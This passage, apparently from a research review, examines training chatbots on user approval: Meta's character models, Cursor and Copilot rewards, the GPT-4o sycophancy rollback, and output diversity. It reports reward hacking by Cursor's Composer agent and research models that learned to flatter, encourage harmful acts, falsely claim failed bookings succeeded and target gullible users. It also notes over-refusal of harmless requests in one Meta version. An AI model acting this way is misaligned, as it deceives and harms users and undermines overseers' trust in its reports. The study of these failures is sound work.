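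Most versions increased engagement, some by a lot, but part of the increase came from adding images rather than from training on better-chosen text. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which accounted for all of that version's 1.7% gain in breadth. Version 10 could also send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues describe as the main source of its improvement.

Depth also leaves out people who never engage, so attracting some of them as light users can lower the average. If 100 users send 20 messages each, and a better model attracts ten more people who send two each, average depth falls from 20 to about 18.4, although nobody is using the product less.

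### How version 12 failed

That peculiarity is unlikely to explain the results for version 12, where depth fell and breadth hardly changed. Based on the reward model's scores, this version should have done very well with users. It won on 70.7% of their prompts, the highest figure of any version, but on only 43.7% of the internal prompts. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable, which is a case of over-optimisation in a live product.

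The reward model had learned from annotators' comparisons, not from thumbs-ups, so the failure shows that a company can select too hard on either signal, not that users' reactions are a worse guide than annotators. Meta responded by treating a win rate above 65% as a warning, with 60% as the ideal, and by watching for large differences between the two sets of prompts.

The difference between the win rates on the two sets looks like the more useful warning. Versions 11 and 14 also had win rates above 65% on users' prompts, and both brought large gains. Version 14 reached 68.1% in Nie and colleagues' results, although they write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit. The two win rates were 27 percentage points apart for version 12 and 11 for version 14, but one failure is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

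### Four biases in users' reactions

After version 12, Meta kept its predictors of user reactions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate replies. Nie and colleagues had found four biases that a model could exploit if the predictors were the reward.

The first is delayed feedback. Users tend to leave a clarifying question unrated and then give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows. A predictor trained on these reactions learns to score long answers above questions, even if the answer was good because of the question.

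Ending bias arises because thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments. The predictor therefore favours flattery and farewells, which Nie and colleagues compare to the sycophancy in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew. Han and colleagues had the same problem with hearts.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies between uses of the product. It is very different in romantic role-play and image generation, for example. Suppose that 90% of reactions to images and 60% of reactions to role-play are positive, and that the two uses are equally common. A predictor based only on the use, not the reply, would rank a random positive example above a random negative one 70% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Han and colleagues' heart predictor scored 85% on a similar test with separate conversations, and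 some of that may have come from recognising the kind of conversation.

Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed. A user who has been delighted for ten messages will probably give an ordinary eleventh message a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues call this confounding context.

Han and colleagues had tested whether a reward model can learn from reactions to unrelated conversations. They took a dataset of paired replies that annotators had compared, and kept one reply from each pair at random. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But choosing at random made every conversation equally likely to contribute a good or a bad reply, so the label couldn't be predicted from the conversation alone. Real reactions don't have this property, which leads to the last two biases.

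Comparing replies to the same prompt removes only the errors that depend on the conversation. Errors that depend on the reply remain, and reinforcement learning can push a model towards increasingly flattering or verbose replies. Ranking a few existing candidates limits the effect of those errors, particularly when another score has more weight in the ranking.

MiniMax, which makes the role-play app Talkie, came to a similar view. According to its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, models trained on raw feedback, such as likes, session duration or number of turns, tended to pick up clickbait-like patterns or drift towards an average style. The company now has annotators stand in for users on the live product. It adjusts their reactions for differences in habits and time of day, and discards examples that fall below a minimum standard of quality, however much people enjoyed them. In its data,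 session duration predicted satisfaction well but the number of turns was less reliable, which is a further reason for caution about Chai's conversation-length signal.

### Stock phrases and emojis

Meta's characters also came to overuse certain phrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of responses, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The developers wrote a program that removed overused phrases from the training examples and from the conversations used as prompts. This cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

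Nie and colleagues also cleaned the prompts because of an experiment with emojis. During reinforcement learning, they deleted every emoji from a reply before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not earn reward directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the conversation history, because language models imitate the style of earlier messages and training can amplify the imitated style.

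Imitation explains why the replies contained emojis, but less obviously why the number of emojis more than doubled. The increase may instead have happened because the reward model gave higher scores to an excitable tone. Replies in that tone usually contain more emojis, so rewarding the words would increase the number of emojis even if the reward model's input contained none. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but in either case hiding the emojis from the reward model did not stop them from spreading.

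Meta's developers also try to catch such habits early. They track features such as length, formatting, emojis and particular phrases, and check whether these are more common in the replies that annotators or reward models prefer. They drop comparisons in which the two replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model is less likely to learn to favour replies for those features. They also limit each character to 3% of the sampled conversations.

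As another safeguard, the developers now train the model on the prompts where the scores of different replies vary most. Choosing the prompts with the lowest reward scores was an unreliable way to find those the model handled worst, because long conversations scored low regardless of quality. That method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

### Does monitoring put things right?

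Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting. If a version refuses too many requests or develops an irritating habit, they see it in the measurements and a later version improves. Some of the results support this. In internal tests, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5, then fell back below 20% by version 9. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

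Other results fit less well. Nie and colleagues cite emojis as a success, saying that their use spiked around versions 11 and 12 and that later changes brought it down. But their full results show emojis in about 16% of replies from those versions, compared with 28% in version 1, and include no figures for later versions. Programming ability fell and never recovered. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, scores dropped from 86.0 for the original Llama model to 66.6 for version 7 and 55.8 for version 14. Few people ask a fictional character to write code, so Meta may have seen little reason to fix this.

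People made the corrections, and they corrected what they measured and considered a fault. Between versions 1 and 8, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63%, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. Training on hearts had also made Meta's assistant more positive and less helpful. A company that counts extra cheerfulness as an improvement will probably not notice when its chatbot has become too cheerful.

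The biggest limitation is that Meta defined success as engagement. Version 13 raised engagement depth by 19.4%, but the A/B test could not show whether its characters were better company or harder to leave. Nie and colleagues report no survey of whether users were glad to have spent the extra time. Their process lets Meta detect when a reward model stops predicting engagement, as happened with version 12, but not when engagement stops reflecting what users want.

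A week is also a short test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that users change what they ask in response to a model's earlier replies, and shows that a model can therefore score better by leading users towards prompts it is good at, without handling any given prompt better. Novelty can also inflate early results. At MiniMax, it sometimes had the opposite effect. Long-term users rejected models that the company considered better, because a familiar character suddenly sounded different.

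### Coding assistants and accepted suggestions

Learning from users should work well for code, because programmers can check the code they are offered. An assistant in a code editor suggests the next few lines, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) reported that learning from edits by the company's staff and volunteers improved its model about as much as doubling the model's size.

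However, acceptance rates are easy to raise in unhelpful ways. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Few people reject a suggested closing bracket, for example. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters are still in the code later, which excludes text that the programmer accepts and then deletes.

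A coding assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. In A/B tests described in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), filters that hid unpromising suggestions increased the acceptance rate but reduced the share of code that the assistant completed.

The maker of the code editor Cursor builds this choice into the reward. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version in which the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

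expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion only if the suggestion's chance of success is above that level. The developers set how cautious the model is by changing the two numbers. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length, among other things.

The training method requires suggestions from the current version of the model, because the new version might not make the same suggestions as an older one. Cursor therefore releases an updated model to users, collects their reactions and trains again. In 2025, this cycle took between 1.5 and 2 hours. Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, so each cycle yields plenty of reactions.

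The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting would benefit from having fewer interruptions, but they wouldn't get more useful code.

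GitHub has published similar figures for a Copilot feature that suggests the next edit. The last column of the table assumes that the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, and that users worked about as much as before.

| 2025 update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
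| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The November update had the largest increase in acceptance rate, yet it probably left users with slightly fewer accepted edits. GitHub had made the feature show fewer suggestions because users complained about getting too many, and users also hid suggestions less often after each update. So most users may well have wanted the change, but GitHub could not have known this from the acceptance rate alone.

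*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions were accepted more often by developers who had accepted more in the past, and more often after longer pauses. As with thumbs-ups in role-play and image generation, a model can predict acceptance fairly well from the situation while learning little about the suggestion.

#### Reward hacking in a coding agent

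Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and deploys it again. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages.

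Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue an instruction in a precise format, and the developers had been discarding examples with invalid instructions. Composer learned to issue invalid instructions on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. The developers closed this loophole by counting such examples as failures.

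In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code that it didn't write could not count against it. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its rate of editing fell sharply, and the developers changed the reward. Meta's heart-trained models had asked too few questions and Composer asked too many because of how their rewards treated questions, not because of how often users needed them.

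Jackson and colleagues argue that, if the reward captures what users want, learning from real users makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will object. Both loopholes were easy to spot because the agent stopped doing its job. The argument is weaker for a chatbot whose users enjoy flattery, because those users have no failing program to complain about.

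#### From users' reactions to an AI grader

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, have taken a different approach. For next-edit suggestions, GitHub uses a large reasoning model to grade each suggestion against written criteria, then uses the grade as the reward. This allows training on code that no user has reacted to, and developers can state directly what makes an edit bad. GitHub later measures user behaviour in an A/B test to decide whether the new model is good enough to release. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and found none strong enough to replace the model from May.

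Rewards that don't come directly from users can still go wrong. While training its code-completion model, GitHub found that early versions wrote overlong suggestions padded with comments, and it had to add a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft report from November, describes the latest system of this kind. One model replaces three that handled different sorts of edit, and an AI grader again supplies the reward by marking each response pass or fail. In the final A/B test, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Users appeared to accept and keep slightly fewer characters, though that could also have been chance.

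Microsoft changed the editor and the model at the same time, so the test doesn't show which change reduced the dismissals. A separate comparison, with the same model in both groups, suggests how much the editor can matter. Not showing people suggestions they had already ignored cut dismissals by 22%.

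## Does training on approval teach flattery and deception?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The usual explanation is that people approve of replies that flatter them, so a model trained on their approval learns to flatter. A failed ChatGPT update made this explanation widely known, and in simulations models have also learned to lie. But an audit of people's recorded choices between replies found only a weak general preference for validation, so approval data may cause sycophancy in more specific ways than the usual explanation suggests.

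### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later the company edited the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

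OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

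Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a candid reply outscores a flattering one by 0.4 points, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.15. The candid reply still leads by 0.25 after any one change and by 0.10 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and reinforcement learning starts to push the model towards flattery. Blaming only one of the changes would be misleading, since removing any of them would put the candid reply back in front.

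OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation that describes the decision in more detail. OpenAI had run A/B tests on several candidate models, and a version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

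Return visits are in theory a better proxy than session length, but here they favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A higher daily return rate during an A/B test is still fairly short-term evidence, because users may need longer to notice that the chatbot praises everything or to find out that its advice was bad.

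Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report a simpler diagnosis than the one OpenAI published, which is that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI only rolled back to the late-March version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. If that version was already sycophantic, the thumbs signal added in April can't be the whole explanation.

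### Users' choices before and after the update

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on another kind of approval, users' choices between two replies. ChatGPT showed users such pairs side by side millions of times a day, and staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. This account comes from Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

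People who worked on the model say early versions that relied heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But those versions did far better than expected with voters on Chatbot Arena, by then called LM Arena, and the approach greatly increased the number of daily users. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. These sources are anonymous and give no figures for how heavily OpenAI weighted users' choices, but their account would explain why the problem began before April.

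After the rollback, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Its next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

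In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave a top position on LM Arena as an example of the goal. In the Journal article that Low reposted, OpenAI responds that it has adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too influential, and that it balances feedback against expert review and safety systems.

Daily use is an awkward target, given OpenAI's own research. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases aren't enough to tell how many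 of the crises would have happened anyway.

By late 2026, OpenAI's models were less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. OpenAI still faces at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.

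OpenAI has also publicly committed to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. None of these statements shows how much weight thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices now have in training, so outsiders can see that the behaviour has improved but can't tell whether OpenAI now relies less on these signals or has found better ways to counteract them.

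### Learning to manipulate simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn worse ways to win approval than flattery. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models. A language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated as thumbs-downs.

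They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a relative of direct preference optimisation that uses ratings of single responses rather than pairs. The updated model held new conversations, and they repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 different starting points across four settings.

| Setting | Weakness in the simulated feedback | What the model learned to do |
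|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Users like encouragement to do something harmful | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Users can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | Users who go ahead enjoy it and rate later replies higher | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Users like agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

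The original model rarely did any of this except in the advice and political settings, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar training had the same effect on Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

#### Targeting a few users

Not everyone in a therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The rest preferred sound advice. The background text about each user hinted at which kind they were, for example by implying that the person was gullible. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still treating everyone else appropriately. The result held when the text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

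The rarity of gameable users is little protection. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and that encouraging a harmful plan gains one point of approval from a gameable user and loses one from anybody else. If the model encourages everyone, average approval changes by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96. If it encourages nobody, approval stays the same. If it encourages only the gameable users, approval rises by 0.02. There is some gain however small the group is, provided that the model can recognise its members and training includes enough of them to learn from.

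Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation.

#### Remedies that failed

The researchers first tried adding safety examples during training. This made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. This helped in some settings, but none of the versions they tried was reliably best.

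In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this as harmful.

In the therapy and political settings, by contrast, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them. It trained on borderline replies that had passed the filter and apparently extrapolated from them. If slightly encouraging replies consistently get more approval than neutral ones, a model can learn that encouragement increases approval without ever training on an extreme example.

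Standard tests also missed much of the harm. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when 2% of users were gameable they were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

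When the researchers asked the trained model to reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so this is weak evidence about anything like intent. But it does suggest that asking a model to think first won't necessarily undo behavior that training has rewarded.

The main limitation is that no real users took part. Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected trouble and built the weaknesses into the feedback, so the experiment can't show how often such behaviour would arise in a commercial product. They concede that their advice setting is unrealistic. The booking setting is the most convincing because it doesn't require gullible users. Anyone who can't see that a tool has failed may thank the chatbot when it falsely says the booking was made.

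### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for similar effects without building in a reward for harm. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose between two messages.

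The researchers trained the models on the messages most of the audience preferred, a form of rejection sampling. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave. The table shows results for this second version, which usually had a higher win rate than the first. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement on the original model. GPT-4o judged whether each message contained false claims, which counted as misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

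| Task and model | Win rate against original | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The paper's figure of 188.6% more disinformation comes from the largest increase, in Qwen's social media posts, although fewer than one in twenty of those posts contained any. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

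Some of the differences are tiny. With 1,024 test products, the increase for Llama's sales pitches amounts to about three more misleading pitches. On a rough calculation, only Qwen's increase on social media is well beyond what chance could produce. The changes mostly point in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but their sizes are uncertain. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

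The examples suggest how instructions to be honest can fail. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, not the product description or article, so an invented detail could make a message more vivid without the audience being able to check it. Real customers can return a case that turns out not to be silicone, but most readers of a news post will never check the death toll.

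El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions from the trained and original Llama models. The trained model won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience, so the gain in sales appeal carries over to people. The false claims may not have caused that gain, because training changed the rest of the writing too.

### How people respond to being affirmed

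Experiments with people provide better evidence about whether users reward replies that serve them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 leading models with humans. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. The figure is relative, so if people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would endorse about 60. People's rate is not necessarily the right one, but endorsing deception is hard to defend as mere politeness.

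The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), covered two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives. Participants rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

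If a developer collected ratings and return visits from these participants, both would favour the sycophantic model, as they did in OpenAI's test of HH. The participants' considered preference might have differed from this momentary one after they learned how the conflict turned out. However, the experiments compared chatbots that differed in sycophancy, whereas two replies to the same prompt in ordinary training data may be equally sycophantic and differ in accuracy, length or clarity. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore don't show how often flattery decides the user's choice.

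Sycophancy probably depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which Willison quotes on his blog, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these two subjects as exceptions.

### Do people's choices reward flattery?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined the choices themselves. They point out that agreement is sycophantic only when it is unwarranted, so telling someone that a correct sum is correct doesn't count. They therefore classified whether users' claims were valid and scored how far each reply agreed with the user.

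They used three public datasets of human choices between replies:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, in which paid workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request
- Chatbot Arena, in which visitors to the site voted on replies
- Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four replies

A language model scored each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The agreement gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The table shows the gap for all claims and for some categories.

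| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People preferred more validating replies on average, but the effect was modest and almost disappeared in Community Alignment. It was often largest when the user was right. These results count against the simple explanation that models learn flattery from annotators who like it. Many of the choices that seem to reward agreement may instead reward accuracy. A model trained on them could still learn the cruder rule that agreement is rewarded, and so agree with users who are wrong.

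The Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring. The gap there was largest for invalid claims about morals and relationships, which are close to the conversations Cheng and colleagues studied. It also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes for the user were low to 16.3 when they were high. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is most like the side-by-side choices ChatGPT's users make, because members of the public choose the reply they like. None of the datasets contains thumbs ratings, which have their own problems, such as ending bias.

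A modest preference in the data can also have a large effect after training. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the comparisons where the replies differed in agreeableness. Suppose a model agrees with the user in half its replies. In each round of training, developers generate pairs of replies, keep the reply users choose from each pair, and train the model until its replies resemble the ones they kept. If agreement wins 59% of the time against disagreement, the model will agree in 54.5% of replies after one round, 71% after five and 87% after ten.

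This calculation assumes that users' preferences stay the same, that no other reward counteracts them, and that users choose agreeable replies because of the agreement itself. The last assumption is doubtful, since agreeable replies may also be more accurate or better written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the choices but did not train models on them, so they did not measure how much sycophancy such training would produce. Their results are evidence against a broad human preference for flattery, but not against the possibility that heavy optimisation on users' votes makes a model flatter them.

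### Other causes of sycophancy

Developers can also introduce sycophancy without using anyone's approval, through the written criteria they give AI graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write such criteria for 20 desirable values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

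The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using either these criteria or criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposite criteria and 37.9% for neutral ones. The gap between the first two had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause the problem. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Replacing users with an AI grader therefore doesn't guarantee less flattery, because the criteria can accidentally reward it.

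Personalisation had a larger effect and required no further training. The researchers gave 14 existing models a short description of the user immediately before a message that invited unwarranted agreement. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone did not explain the effect.

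The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the description from the message. With about 32,000 tokens of science and mathematics in between, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no personal information. Long conversations that revealed a user's personality also increased agreement, even when no description came first.

These figures measure changes in a model's behaviour, so they are not directly comparable with the agreement gaps in people's choices, which measure differences between replies. The user descriptions were also synthetic, and real ones may be sparser or contain errors. But the result supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. A chatbot that stores facts about its users may flatter them more, even without further training on thumbs-up ratings.

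## Why does selecting for approval reduce the variety of what a model writes?

Approval sometimes rewards worse answers, such as flattering ones, but selecting for it can reduce variety even when it rewards better ones. If slightly more people like warm replies than plain ones, and a developer measures this perfectly, training on the result still makes plain replies rarer, including for the people who preferred them. Better measurement would not prevent this, because the loss comes from the selection itself.

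### How to measure variety

Output diversity is how much a model's responses differ from one another. Diversity within a prompt is how much the replies vary when someone sends the same request many times. Diversity across prompts is how much the replies to different requests vary, so a model that opens every condolence letter and every product review with the same phrase has little of it. Diversity across users is how much the replies to different users vary.

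A model can have one kind of diversity without the others. A chatbot that always wrote to each user's taste would give any one person similar replies, while its users as a group would see a wide range. The opposite can happen too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research in which writers who got ideas from a language model produced stories that were rated more creative individually but were more alike as a set.

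If a model's replies fall into a few categories with known probabilities, the usual measure of their variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the categories, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Because −log p is large when p is small, entropy measures the average rarity of what the model writes. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines diversity similarly. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that chooses evenly among n answers has an entropy of log n. Raising e to the power H therefore gives the effective number of equally likely options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies this interpretation to a model's choice of the next token.

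Real replies don't come sorted into categories, and almost every long reply is unique word for word. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, therefore use four measures:

- the number of distinct word sequences, compared with the number that random choice would produce
- the average distance between the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning
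- the Vendi score, which turns the similarities between embeddings into an effective number of different replies
- the logical relation between pairs of replies, such as contradiction, according to a classifier

Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can disagree. In one model that reasons before it answers, post-training raised the variety of wording in short stories from 0.23 to 0.80 but cut the variety of meaning from 0.54 to 0.20.

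### One round of selection

Suppose a model answers a certain question in three ways. Half its answers are plain, 30% are warm and 20% disagree with what the user seems to think. Users give a thumbs-up to 10% of the plain answers, 14% of the warm ones and 6% of the ones that disagree. The developers keep only the answers with a thumbs-up and train the model until its answers have the same mix as the ones they kept.

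| | Plain | Warm | Dissenting | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |
| Thumbs-ups per 1,000 answers | 50 | 42 | 12 | |
| Share after | 48% | 40% | 12% | 0.97 |

The overall thumbs-up rate rises from 10.4% to about 11.2%. The effective number of styles falls only from 2.8 to 2.6, but dissenting answers become about 42% rarer. The votes accurately reflected what readers liked, but fewer of the readers who liked dissenting answers will now get one.

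A round of selection doesn't always reduce entropy. If the model had started with 80% plain, 15% warm and 5% dissenting answers, the same thumbs-up rates would have changed those shares to 77%, 20% and 3%, and entropy would have risen slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63. The more even split between plain and warm answers would have raised entropy by more than the decline in dissenting answers lowered it. A developer who tracks only total entropy could therefore miss the loss of a minority style.

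The size of the change depends on how many candidates people choose from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related procedure in which a user picks a favourite from K outputs and the next model trains on the picks. In one round, no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K, so a choice among four can at most quadruple it. If the procedure repeats indefinitely with no fresh human data, only the outputs with the highest reward remain.

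### The penalty for leaving the starting model

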